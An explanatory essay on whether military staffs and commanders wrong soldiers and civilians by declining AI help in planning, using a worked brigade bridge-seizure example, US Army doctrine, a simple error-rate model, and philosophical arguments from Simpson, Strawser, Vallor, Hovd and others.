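# Is It Wrong to Refuse AI Help in Military Planning?

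## How military staffs plan, and where AI comes in

Military planning turns an assigned mission into an order that units can carry out. A commander is responsible for the result, but a staff of officers and enlisted personnel does most of the work, gathering information, preparing plans and writing orders on the commander's behalf. In *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, Jensen and Tadross (2023) write that the method has changed only incrementally over the past hundred years, and that PowerPoint took a generation to replace acetate sheets.

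Large language models may change planning faster. These are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can read, write and answer questions. They can condense a long order, propose a plan and play the role of the enemy. Some writers hold that a staff which refuses such help is careless with lives. Others hold that officers ought to refuse at least part of it, because it would weaken the judgement and responsibility that command depends on. Both positions depend on how planners spend their time.

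### Seven steps to a bridge

The U.S. Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process. *FM 6-0* (2014), an Army manual for commanders and staffs, describes it step by step. Suppose that at 18:00 a division orders one of its brigades, a few thousand soldiers in several battalions, to seize a road bridge within 24 hours. An enemy company has dug in on the far bank. The fight should take about three hours, which leaves 21 hours to plan and prepare.

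Commanders are supposed to leave at least two-thirds of the available time to subordinate units, so the brigade staff has at most seven of the 21 hours and must issue its order by 01:00. The battalions then have fourteen hours. If they follow the same rule, they spend four hours and forty minutes on their own plans and leave the rest to their companies. The companies need that time because they make the crossing, and a company commander who receives the order late cannot study the riverbank or rehearse. Small units may have only one or two hours to plan, short of sleep and unsure of the enemy, according to the U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*. Headquarters often break the rule. In *Planning* (2025), Esli Pitts, a retired colonel who coached units in training, recalls that newly formed staffs consistently denied their subordinates the two-thirds.

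*Receipt of mission* takes the first 15 minutes. The operations cell on duty alerts the staff, and each section updates its running estimate, a standing summary of its field, such as fuel, ammunition or enemy strength. The executive officer, who manages the staff, draws up a timetable. The commander gives brief guidance, and a first warning order lets the battalions start moving. The commander and staff also assess how experienced and rested the staff is.

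*Mission analysis* comes next, and the U.S. Army treats it as the most important step because later planning cannot solve a problem the staff has misunderstood. According to Pitts, a newer Army manual, FM 5-0, proposes spending 30 per cent of the planning time on it, or just over two hours in the brigade's case. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, divides the step into 18 tasks. The intelligence section studies the ground and works out what the enemy could do. Other sections search the division's order for specified tasks (seize the bridge) and implied ones (clear the approach road of mines, stop the defenders from blowing up the spans). In Pitts's example of a river crossing, a weak staff just copies "conduct river crossing" into its task list, while a strong one asks where the river is narrow enough and the banks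 firm enough to cross. The executive officer or operations officer then drafts a mission statement, and the commander approves it and adds the purpose and desired end state, usually in three to five sentences.

At about 20:20 the planners turn to *course of action development*. A course of action is one candidate plan for the mission, which sets out who does what, where, when and why. FM 5-0 proposes 20 per cent of the time for this step, about an hour and twenty-five minutes. The planners begin with force ratios. The Army's starting figure for attacking a prepared position is three to one, so attacking a dug-in company takes roughly a battalion. The Army forbids planners to recommend a plan on this arithmetic alone. Suppose they produce two candidates. The road plan sends a battalion straight at the bridge behind heavy artillery fire. The ford plan uses one battalion to hold the defenders'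 attention while another wades across the river, four kilometres downstream, and attacks them from behind. Each plan has to be feasible, acceptable in its risks, suited to the commander's intent, complete, and clearly different from the other. Staffs under pressure are tempted to neglect the last requirement and present one serious plan beside a few that are not meant to be chosen.

In the fourth step, *course of action analysis*, the staff wargames a plan, playing it through move by move against a thinking opponent to find its weaknesses before the commander chooses it. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. The operations officer plays the brigade, the executive officer controls the game, and specialists in artillery, supply, law and other fields check each move. When the battalion enters the ford, the enemy sends a reserve towards it, and the brigade answers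 with artillery on the road the reserve must use. If the artillery officer finds that the guns cannot reach that road, the plan has to change. A recorder enters the results in a synchronisation matrix, a table showing what each unit does and when.

The brigade's timetable allows an hour and a quarter for the wargame, ending at 23:00. Pitts has observed that wargames usually take place late at night and that participants soon answer "no change" when their turn comes. The gaps in the plan then appear during the fighting. Mortars run out of ammunition, for instance, because nobody planned when to move more forward.

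*Comparison* and *approval* take half an hour. The staff ranks the plans against criteria it set during mission analysis, often in a weighted table. The sample table in the U.S. Army manual compares two plans on five criteria, with double weight on manoeuvre and on mass, and the lower total is better. One plan scores 10 and the other 11. Raising the weight on mass from two to three produces a tie, which supports the Army's caution that these totals rest on subjective judgements. The commander may pick a plan, alter one, or reject them and send the staff back to the third step. The commander also decides how much risk to accept, but needs the division commander's consent to any risk that could endanger the division's mission.

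That leaves ninety minutes for *orders production*. The staff turns the chosen sketch into a full order with annexes, checks the parts against one another and against the division's order, and brings it to the commander for approval.

The fastest shortcut in planning is for the commander to have the staff develop a single course of action and then to wargame it mentally, relying on experience. Units also take shortcuts that the Army does not recommend. In 2015 the Center for Army Lessons Learned reported that units short of time often skipped whole steps, that most trainers thought this a mistake, and that a decade of observation pointed to a significant loss of the ability to plan in detail. Language models had no part in that decline. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) adds that staffs need time and training to become expert in the process.

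### Which steps AI tools can do

Most of the new tools are decision-support systems, which analyse information or recommend options while a person makes the decision. Their most obvious use is reading. A language model can go through the division's order and its annexes, list the tasks and constraints, and point out where two paragraphs conflict. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean design study, gives a language model this job at the start of planning and combines the model with software that processes other kinds of data, such as imagery.

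In an early experiment, staff of Scale AI, a company that works with the U.S. Defense Department, built a language model called Hermes for a planning exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. They loaded it with military doctrine, including an adversary's, along with open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. Student planners asked it about trade links, election dates and how a given country uses its submarines, and used the answers to refine their own courses of action and the enemy's. Jensen and Tadross judged it a success, but Tadross worked for Scale AI, and their evidence was a log of questions and informal talks with the students. They found Hermes outstanding on questions of doctrine, but noted that language models in general tended to be poor at distances and counting.

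Tools can also draft courses of action. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines an experimental one, COA-GPT. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, expects such systems to produce several options and reduce the workload of commanders and staffs, but warns against trusting their numbers too much. The bridge brigade's planners could enter the mission, the available units and the terrain, and have a road plan, a ford plan and perhaps a third that nobody had considered, well before 21:45.

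In the wargame, a model with access to the enemy's doctrine can play the enemy commander, and unlike the intelligence officer, it doesn't get tired. Park and colleagues note that researchers have already had language models play the leaders of opposing states in simulated crises. Writing the order may be the easiest step to hand over, because an order follows a fixed format, much of its content is already in the synchronisation matrix, and checking annexes against the main text means comparing documents.

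Approval is different, because a decision-support system leaves the choice to the commander. The distinction between supporting a decision and making it is not always clear. Park and colleagues want to automate a planning phase that includes selecting a course of action, but they describe the result as support for commanders. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well complete systems of this sort perform, because most of the technical details and test results are secret.

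### Load, trust and error

Six terms from psychology and the study of automation recur in the dispute.

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory and attention. For example, a brigade's operations officer, late in the evening, is keeping track of two plans, the positions of several battalions and the range of the guns, and forgets that the engineers need two hours to come forward.

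Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it fails to flag. For example, a staff might send a battalion to a ford because the software marked it passable, even though a patrol has reported that the river is flooded.

Algorithm aversion is the reverse error of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. For example, the intelligence officer might discard the tool's estimate of when the enemy reserve will arrive because the tool was wrong once last week, and use a guess instead, even though such guesses have been wrong more often.

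Calibrated reliance lies between these errors and means following advice as often as its actual reliability justifies. For example, a staff that knows its tool is good at reading orders but poor at assessing rivers accepts the task list after a quick check but sends someone to inspect the ford.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even after learning that it is flawed. Suppose an AI tool's first draft of a plan uses a ford that turns out to be flooded. The staff may then spend an hour looking for another crossing nearby when it should be reconsidering the whole route. A colonel's sketch on a whiteboard can have the same effect.

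Skill loss is the decline of a practical or moral ability that people no longer exercise because a machine does the work. For example, after a year of machine-drafted plans, the brigade loses its network connection and finds that nobody on the staff can draft a sound crossing plan unaided.

Detecting automation bias or algorithm aversion requires a record of how reliable the tool has been on similar problems, not just a count of how often officers follow its advice. Without that record, an observer cannot tell whether an officer who overrules the tool about the ford is being stubborn or is right. For river crossings under fire, the record will usually be sparse.

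### What counts as refusing

People in quite different roles can refuse AI. An officer may decline to consult an available tool, as when the intelligence officer plays the enemy from memory. This affects only that officer's share of the work, and colleagues may make up for it.

A commander may bar the tool from one step and still allow heavy use everywhere else. A brigade commander could let officers use it to read the division's order and write the brigade's own, but forbid it during course of action development so that they form their own ideas first. Rank can also blur the line between a personal choice and a ban. Jensen and Tadross open with an invented colonel who dislikes a language model's findings and demands that a major on the planning team stop using it.

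If an armed force bars AI from planning altogether, no staff may use it, even the most exhausted or least experienced. An individual planner who obeys the ban has not personally chosen to refuse AI help.

A supplier's refusal to sell is different from all of these. If a company will not provide its model to an army, or provides it only on terms that exclude certain uses, the brigade lacks the tool, but nobody in the chain of command has turned help down. The company does not command the soldiers at the bridge, and its reasons may have nothing to do with planning. Evidence that AI help produces safer plans would therefore count directly against a commander's refusal, but it would count against a company's only with a further argument about what companies owe to armies. An officer who reads a tool's advice and then rejects it is not refusing help either, because that is part of using such a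 tool properly.

AI planning tools also differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. A planning tool produces text, tables and sketches. At the bridge, people at brigade, battalion and company level read the plan and can question it before anyone enters the water. The objection that a machine should not decide to kill therefore does not directly apply to a planning tool. A related worry is that the human decision may not be a real one when a tired commander approves, at 23:30, a plan that no one on the staff devised.

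Targeting is the selection and approval of particular people or objects for attack. It is narrower than planning, but the two overlap because a wargame also produces lists of targets. The language model Claude has already helped to prioritise potential targets in the U.S. military's Maven Smart System, according to Park and colleagues.

Suppose a planning staff has too little time and an AI tool at hand, and a human commander will choose the plan and answer for it. Does declining the tool's help at a given step wrong the soldiers and civilians whom the plan puts at risk? That depends partly on how a plan made with the tool compares with the one the same tired staff would have produced without it in the same seven hours, and partly on whether commanders and staffs owe it to those soldiers and civilians to do some of the thinking themselves.

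## The case that AI help must be used

*The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct statement of the charge that refusing AI is irresponsible. Two of its four authors worked at the Netherlands Defence Academy and two at Tilburg University. They think writers on the ethics of military AI have concentrated too much on what machines do badly and on autonomous weapons, which come at the end of a long chain of decisions. They draw a square with quarters for the strengths and weaknesses of machines and of people, and place most of the existing literature in the quarter for machine weaknesses. For example, writers worry about software that misidentifies a target but seldom ask how often tired staff misread their orders.

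The paper is short and does not number its premises, some of which are implicit. They can be put like this:

1. Planners have to deal with more information than people can process in the time available.
2. Under those conditions people fall back on biases, make mistakes and work slowly.
3. AI can do much of the same work faster and on more data.
4. A staff that uses AI will therefore produce better plans, sooner, than the same staff without it.
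5. Worse or later plans put soldiers and civilians at greater risk.
6. It is wrong to leave people exposed to a risk one could have reduced, unless there is a good enough reason.

They conclude that ignoring what AI can do would be "irresponsible and unethical".

### How well the premises hold

The claims about overload and error are the easiest to accept. Meerveld and colleagues point to groupthink among intelligence analysts. They also describe aviators who are given an initial list of good battle positions and have to find the best ones, but stay anchored to the list. Time pressure makes such biases more likely, and armed forces draw on more and more open-source data. The bridge brigade fits this description well. But overload is only a reason to relieve the staff, and AI is one of several ways to do that. The commander could ask for a single course of action, or the division could send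 a shorter order.

The evidence that AI can do the work was thin when they wrote. Besides reading and wargaming, they suggest uses such as analysing terrain, finding objects in satellite images and detecting from sensor data that a planner is overloaded. None of their examples is a trial comparing how a staff planned an operation with and without a tool. The text tools they name, Quillbot and Wordtune, are much weaker than current language models, so the premise that AI can do the work is easier to defend now than in early 2023. They concede that every learning system has assumptions built into it and learns from records of past human decisions, which may be biased. They also concede that people still do better at some highly complex tasks. These concessions are hard to reconcile with their statement that each step of planning lends itself to automation.

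A worse plan usually means more danger, but different plans endanger different people. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, gives the example of the 1999 Kosovo war, in which about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody. Bombing from a lower altitude would have been more precise but more dangerous for the aircrews. At the bridge, a plan with twice as much artillery might save soldiers in the assault battalion but kill people who live on the far bank. Anyone who says that a tool produces better plans first has to say how much each of these lives counts.

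Almost everyone agrees that leaving people exposed to avoidable risk needs a good reason, but they disagree about which reasons are good enough. Meerveld and colleagues describe their approach as consequentialist, meaning they judge a practice by its results. Some officers believe commanders owe it to their soldiers to think a plan through themselves. They see this as a reason to decline AI help even if the results are slightly worse, a view the paper does not address.

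The paper's conclusion is also narrower than its title. A commander who tests a tool, finds it poor at assessing rivers and bars it from course of action development has not ignored the tool's capabilities. Two of the paper's authors have since written about responsibility in a way that leaves room for such a decision. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025), a policy note for an international commission that the Dutch government launched, bases its advice on a framework for judging military AI in context. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), a follow-up in the same journal as the original paper, presents a context-specific assessment.

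### Soldiers and patients

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that if an AI tool plans better than the staff, the commander must follow its recommendations even when nobody can explain them.

Simpson starts with the second game of a 2016 Go match between Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind. On its 37th move, AlphaGo placed a stone where expert commentators thought no good player would. The program estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at one in 10,000. Later commentators regarded it as the move that won the game. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects planning tools to have it too. If he is right, experienced officers would reject some of the most valuable plans.

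He imagines a tool that recommends sending a tank into a town, though an army would normally send infantry because tanks are vulnerable in streets. The tool may have calculated that there are almost no enemy infantry nearby, and that a tank can dislodge the defenders before they finish preparing positions that block a crucial bridge. The commander may see only the recommendation, which by every rule she has learned looks likely to lose the tank and its crew.

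Some writers on medical ethics hold that AI diagnosis can damage trust between doctor and patient, or take away the patient's part in the decision, even when it leads to better treatment. Simpson accepts that this could justify limits on AI in medicine. Patients are entitled to risk their own health by turning down an AI's recommendation because nobody can explain it. But when a commander turns down a better plan, other people bear the risk. Soldiers in a professional army consented to danger when they joined, and they can't withdraw that consent before a particular operation. In return, their superiors have a duty to expose them only to the risk that the campaign requires. Simpson concludes that commanders are not free to give up better results for "softer" values such as being able to explain a decision. If a system's plans would let commanders achieve their objective at less risk to their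 soldiers and to civilians, and "this is known within their military", they have a duty to comply.

The contrast is convincing about consent, and even more so for the civilians near the bridge, who never consented to anything. But explanations also let users check an AI's output, as well as helping doctors respect a patient's wishes. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) deals with tort law, under which people can claim compensation for harm that others carelessly cause. It argues that statistical superiority alone doesn't create a duty to use AI, and that any duty to follow an AI's output depends on whether the user can find out how the system reached it and so check it. That reason applies to a brigade staff as much as to a doctor. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, recommends that armed forces prioritise explainable systems even if they lose some performance.

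Simpson's condition that the tool be known to be superior is also hard to meet, for reasons he gives himself. A staff can train with a tool for months and build up a record of its performance, but it trains against colleagues, and the real enemy may behave differently. Enemies also adapt during a war, so the record can go out of date. After a battle, nobody can observe what would have happened under the plan the commander rejected. An army can at best know roughly how often the tool does well in a given kind of situation, while on a particular night the commander may know something more specific, such as that a patrol has just found the ford flooded. Simpson allows for this, since he expects commanders to confirm that the situation suits the tool before they follow it. That check may require much of the judgement that his argument seems to make unnecessary.

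The tool's objective also matters. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. This does no harm in a board game, but a planning tool built the same way would choose a 90 per cent chance of taking a bridge with heavy losses over an 89 per cent chance of taking it with light ones.

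Even a plan that lowers the total risk may raise it for some soldiers. If the tool's plan moves the main attack to the ford, the companies at the road are safer but the company in the water is in more danger. Simpson thinks such a shift can be justified, but notes that the soldiers affected may never learn of it. He also thinks these tools shift blame away from commanders, which opponents of AI help see as a reason to refuse it.

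### Unnecessary risk and feasible precautions

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, generalizes the claim that superiors must not expose soldiers to needless danger into what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. As Olsthoorn quotes it, the principle says that someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that doesn't violate justice, make the world worse, or expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Strawser used it in 2010 to argue that armed forces are obliged to use uncrewed aircraft, since they protect pilots who would otherwise be in danger.

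In the bridge example, the brigade commander gives the order and the soldiers who have to cross are at risk. If a ten-minute AI check of the artillery plan would prevent some of them from dying, the principle requires the commander to run it. In Strawser's own case, an uncrewed aircraft certainly takes the pilot out of the cockpit, whereas a planning tool leaves every soldier at the river and changes only the likelihood that they have a good plan. The commander therefore needs evidence about that likelihood before the principle can require the check.

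In *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, Galliott answers Strawser by taking up the objection that something is wrong with fighting when only one side is in danger. That objection has little bearing on a planning tool, because the soldiers who carry out the plan are still in danger. Olsthoorn makes a more relevant point, that someone who rejects drones because they are free of risk may end up endangering both soldiers and local people merely to prove their valour. A staff that declines a reliable tool out of professional pride would be open to the same criticism.

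Strawser's principle mainly protects one's own soldiers. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes staffs as well as commanders, must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the duty to take precautions is also part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

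States generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, so new tools can make the duty more demanding. Suppose the division's order has 200 pages of annexes, and one annex lists a clinic 150 metres from a planned artillery target. At 22:00 an exhausted staff may have no practical way to reread them all. If a language model can search them in two minutes, checking them is feasible, and an officer who declines to use the model needs a reason.

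This is much weaker than a duty to let AI write the plan. Article 57 requires verification and care but does not specify how a staff must achieve them. Accepting the tool's list of targets without checking it would also count against a staff under the article. Nor can the article require the impossible. A contribution published by IIHL (2021), the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, places the duty on people who have the authority and practical ability to take a given precaution. If an army has banned the tool, any complaint about the missing check should therefore be directed at those who imposed the ban.

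Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, also sees a moral problem with abstaining. He writes that refusing AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm or protect one's own forces may be a form of "dirty hands", the position of a leader who cannot avoid doing some wrong whatever they choose. In his view, a commander who prefers a familiar human process to a more precise but less proven tool accepts avoidable harm in order to feel morally safe. But he adds that a simpler, more predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands, and that commanders must not use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the situation at hand. Simpson would have the commander follow the strange recommendation about the tank if the tool's record is good enough, whereas Filler would first want to know whether anyone understands the tool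 well enough to use it.

### From a better tool to a better plan

All these duties assume that a staff plans better with the tool than without it, which is the weakest part of the case. Showing that the tool itself plans well is not enough, because officers review its draft before issuing the final order, and they may approve a bad draft or reject a good one.

A small model makes the problem easier to see. Let *h* be the chance that the staff's own plan is flawed, and *a* the chance that the AI's plan is flawed. Let *c* be the chance that the staff catches a flawed AI plan, and *r* the chance that it wrongly rejects a sound one. Whenever the staff rejects the AI's plan, it uses its own. The chance of ending up with a flawed plan is then

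*a*(1 − *c*) + [*ac* + (1 − *a*)*r*]*h*

The first term covers flawed AI plans that nobody catches. The bracket is the chance that the staff rejects the AI's plan, rightly or wrongly. Multiplying it by *h* gives the chance that the staff rejects the plan and replaces it with a flawed one.

Suppose an exhausted staff has an excellent tool, so that *h* is 0.52 and *a* is 0.03. The staff catches half of the flawed AI plans (*c* = 0.5) and rejects 40 per cent of the sound ones (*r* = 0.4). Out of a thousand AI plans, 30 are flawed, and 15 of those get through. The staff also rejects 388 of the 970 sound plans. Together with the 15 flawed plans it caught, that leaves it with 403 plans to write itself, of which about 210 are flawed. In total, about 225 plans in a thousand are flawed (0.22), compared with 520 without the tool.

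A rested, expert staff with a mediocre tool might have an *h* of 0.10 and an *a* of 0.30, with *c* and *r* as before. Of 1,000 AI plans, 300 are flawed, and the staff misses 150 of them. It rejects 430 plans in all and writes replacements, 43 of which are flawed. That makes 193 flawed plans in a thousand, or about 0.19, nearly twice the rate the staff would have managed alone. The staff would do better with the tool only if it caught more than about 84 per cent of the flawed plans.

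| Flawed plans per thousand | Staff alone | Staff checks the AI's plan | Staff always accepts the AI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted staff, excellent tool | 520 | 225 | 30 |
| Expert staff, mediocre tool | 100 | 193 | 300 |

These numbers are illustrative. Realistic values for *h* and *a* have to come from trials that compare AI plans with human ones, and values for *c* and *r* from experiments on how soldiers respond to machine advice. The model also treats every flaw as equally serious, although a missing fuel delivery and a flooded ford are very different mistakes.

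The last column shows both what is right and what is dangerous about Simpson's argument. The exhausted staff causes most of its remaining flawed plans by rejecting hundreds of sound ones and writing worse ones. If it knew how good the tool was and complied every time, it would have 30 flawed plans instead of 225. Under the same policy, the expert staff would go from 193 to 300. An army that believed its tool was excellent when it was mediocre would therefore be ordering its best staffs to make more errors.

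The tool helps when the share of flawed plans among the AI plans the staff accepts is smaller than *h*. In the two examples, that share is 15 in 597 (about 2.5 per cent) for the exhausted staff and 150 in 570 (about 26 per cent) for the expert staff.

So a tool that plans better than the staff will always help, as long as the staff rejects flawed plans at least as often as sound ones. This seems to rescue the argument of Meerveld and colleagues, but it depends on two doubtful assumptions. Because the formula uses the same *h* for the staff's own plan in every situation, it assumes that this plan is no more likely to be flawed when the AI's plan was flawed, or when the staff has just spent an hour reading and rejecting the AI's plan. But difficult ground or a clever enemy will tend to cause flaws in both plans. A staff that rejects a draft at 22:30 also has less time to write its own, and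 may be anchored to the draft it rejected.

Suppose the tool is slightly better than the staff, with *a* at 0.08 and *h* at 0.10, and *c* and *r* unchanged. If the model's assumption holds, the tool lowers the number of flawed plans from 100 in a thousand to about 81. But if the late start doubles the flaw rate of plans the staff writes after a rejection, the number rises to about 122, even though the tool is a better planner than the staff.

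The model also gives some support to the case for explainable tools. Suppose the staff accepts every plan from an opaque tool because nobody can check them, and 50 in a thousand are flawed. Another tool produces 80 flawed plans in a thousand but explains them well enough for the staff to catch 56, while wrongly rejecting only 92 of the 920 sound ones. If the staff replaces the rejected plans with its own, and one in ten of those is flawed, it ends up with about 39 flawed plans. A commander who chose the second tool would protect the soldiers better, even though it is the weaker planner. Explanations don't always work this well, but when they do, the conflict Simpson describes between good results and explainable decisions disappears.

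### Who sets the pace

Another objection is that AI creates the overload it is supposed to relieve. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two reasons decision-makers run short of time. Sometimes the situation allows very little, as when a nuclear missile may land less than thirty minutes after launch. In other cases people create the shortage by expecting human decisions to keep up with the machine.

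Even when the situation itself leaves little time, AI may not save any. Advocates of AI in nuclear early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system can raise a false alarm, and that the consequences of a mistake would be so terrible that someone has to check every warning. Checking may use up all the time the system saved. The same could happen, less severely, at the bridge. If the tool drafts a plan in five minutes and the staff needs ninety to check it properly, the process takes ten minutes longer than the eighty-five the brigade had set aside to draft its own.

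Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports about Israel's use of AI in Gaza as an example of a shortage of time that people create. The reports concern targeting and rest on anonymous sources. According to these reports, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The equivalent in planning would be a division that gives its brigades three hours to plan instead of seven, or asks for six courses of action instead of two, because it has learned they have AI. The staff would then be as overloaded as before, with less time to check what the tool produced.

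Supporters of AI help reply that how fast a staff must plan depends on the enemy. Meerveld and colleagues write that the aim is to observe, orient, decide and act faster than the opponent. If the other side uses AI to speed this up, a staff that plans by hand may finish a careful plan only after the situation has changed. Filler writes that competition with China has made Americans more afraid that hesitation could become a strategic liability, but he worries that this fear will lead armed forces to field systems before understanding those systems' limits.

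The reply is strong when the enemy really controls the deadline. Suppose enemy reinforcements will reach the bridge early, the expert staff has only three hours, and its own flaw rate rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The mediocre tool that did harm before now helps. With *c* and *r* unchanged, the staff produces 322 flawed plans in a thousand with the tool instead of 400 without it, and even a staff with no time to check anything would produce 300.

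If the division shortened the deadline because its brigades had the tool, the fair comparison is with the seven hours the staff would have had without it, when 100 plans in a thousand would have been flawed. The number is now 322, so the tool can't fairly be credited with reducing it from 400. The division could also have given the saved time to the units that need it. If the brigade issued its order two hours early, the battalions would have sixteen hours to prepare instead of fourteen.

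In a real war the two causes are hard to separate, because each side speeds up in response to the other. Amoroso and colleagues want states to resist this through a treaty or, failing that, through national doctrine and military manuals. The objection belongs at that level, because a brigade commander who turns the tool off at 18:00 does not slow the enemy, and any delay harms the soldiers at the bridge.

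### Helping commanders to judge for themselves

AI could also strengthen a senior commander's own judgement without supplying a finished plan. Such proposals often concern generals' advice to governments on whether to go to war, but they apply to planning as well. Commanders rely heavily on intuition, especially when time is short. Good intuition comes from long practice and lets an expert see quickly what matters in a complicated situation, but bias and fatigue impair it.

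A tool could weigh terrain, weather, the forces on both sides and the civilians in the area, and narrow a long list of possible courses of action to a few worth considering. It could draw diagrams that help the commander picture the battlefield accurately. A watch or ring could measure heart rate and hours of sleep, and warn a commander who has not noticed how tired they are.

These uses differ in how much they leave to the commander. A shortlist leaves less choice than it seems to, because the commander never considers the options the tool left off and may give too much weight to the one at the top. The model of flawed plans therefore applies to it almost unchanged. A diagram is easier to check against the map and patrol reports. A warning about lack of sleep contains no plan, and if it is wrong the commander loses perhaps an hour's rest. Refusing that warning is harder to justify than refusing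 a draft plan, although the device collects intimate data, and people ordered to wear one may reasonably regard it as surveillance.

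## The case for refusing AI help

Most arguments for refusing AI help come from writers who would accept some of it. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff School, say in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that they do not oppose AI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) goes further in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calling a complete reversal of automation in war "perhaps even ideal", but she doubts that it is practical.

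The case rests on four claims: officers learn judgement by planning, a staff comes to understand a plan by making it, responsibility weakens when software devises the plan, and the effort of planning restrains the use of force. Each could be true even if the tool's plan were better on paper than the staff's.

### Judgement comes from practice

Vallor calls the loss of moral skill "moral deskilling". She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by habit. A child becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first under the guidance of someone honest, and eventually knows what to tell whom, and when. Aristotle called this ability to see what a situation requires when no rule settles it *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Vallor accepts that the skill is not enough to make someone virtuous, since people can know what is right and not do it, but nobody can be virtuous without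 it, and it needs practice.

Her own examples are armed robots, cyber defence and software that ranks the members of a terrorist network as targets. Ringquist and Thompson apply the argument to commanders and their staffs. At the bridge, someone has to decide how close to the clinic the artillery may fire, and whether to put one company in more danger at the ford so that others are safer on the road. An officer who has to draw these decisions on a map learns to notice them. Ringquist and Thompson add that deferring is also a habit and forms character as much as judging does. A staff that accepts the tool's draft every night for a year becomes practised at deferring. They connect this with *akrasia*, Aristotle's word for weakness of will. Late at night, officers may know that they ought to think the plan through and still take the quick answer.

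Vallor gives two reasons why losing skill would matter. One concerns supervision. She argues that a person is fit to overrule a decision only after making many decisions of the same kind and having them corrected by experts. In the model of flawed plans, a practised staff using the tool that explains its plans well ended up with about 39 flawed plans in a thousand. Suppose that after some years without practice the staff catches only 20 of the tool's 80 flawed plans instead of 56, and that three in ten of its own plans are flawed instead of one in ten. The total rises to about 94, close to the 100 that the practised staff would have had with no tool at all. When the tool fails, the total is 300. Practising can also add flawed plans. If the staff makes every fifth plan by hand, it has about 51 flawed plans in a thousand instead of 39, unless the plans it makes by hand are for exercises. All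 these numbers are invented, and how fast planners lose their skill would have to be measured.

Vallor's other reason is that moral skill has value apart from its results. She compares it with handicraft, saying it would be sad if no human could make beautiful objects, even if machines made all the ones we wanted. She thinks losing moral skill would be far worse, because military virtue separates soldiers from mercenaries and lets soldiers return to civilian life as members of a moral community. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, add that good character stays with soldiers after they leave the service, so an army that prevents them from forming it deprives them of something they would have kept.

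The main critic of this argument is Sigurd Hovd of the Peace Research Institute Oslo. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) quotes a later paper in which Vallor claims that soldiers can acquire military virtues only in war, not in a classroom or even a simulator. He replies that most soldiers see too little war to form habits there, and that if people could learn to judge an army's conduct only in war, civilians could not judge it. His counterexample is Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot whom Vallor herself admires. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers, Thompson landed between the advancing troops and fleeing civilians. Hovd traces Thompson's courage partly to his church, the scouts and a family that denounced racism in Georgia.

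This is a good answer to the claim that only war forms moral character, but it works less well for planning. Thompson could see the massacre, but a planner has to work out from a map, a timetable and the range of the guns that a sound-looking fire plan will hit a clinic. A good upbringing does not teach that. Hovd accepts that people may have to learn new practical skills before they can apply their character to a new situation, and those skills are a large part of the job in a headquarters.

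Hovd also thinks Vallor looks for deskilling in the wrong place. He argues that an army keeps much of its moral knowledge in its roles, rules and procedures, and that moving knowledge from officers' heads into the design of a system does no harm as long as the institution still has it. He worries instead about changes that leave people as capable as before but make their abilities useless, as when a basketball league changes its rules and a star player's main strength no longer counts. The bridge brigade's legal adviser, for example, checks each move in the wargame. If software plays the game in four minutes and nobody meets, the adviser knows as much law as ever but has no chance to object, and extra practice for individual officers would not fix that.

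Vallor admits that whether a technology deskills people depends on how they use it. Computers relieved many office workers of filing and copying and gave them harder work. She also notes that armies can dull moral judgement without computers by giving officers templates and decision trees to follow.

### Knowing why the plan is as it is

The first chapter of *MCDP 5* (1997), the U.S. Marine Corps' current manual on the theory of planning, describes planning as a way of learning about a situation. Few plans unfold as imagined, but the people who made them understand the situation better and so make better decisions later.

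Suppose the brigade attacks at 15:00, and at 15:20 the lead company finds the ford too deep. The officers who compared crossing points the night before remember a shallow stretch upstream. They rejected it because trucks would sink into the bank, but infantry can cross there. A staff that received a finished plan has the synchronisation matrix but doesn't know about the shallow stretch, and may have ten minutes to find it.

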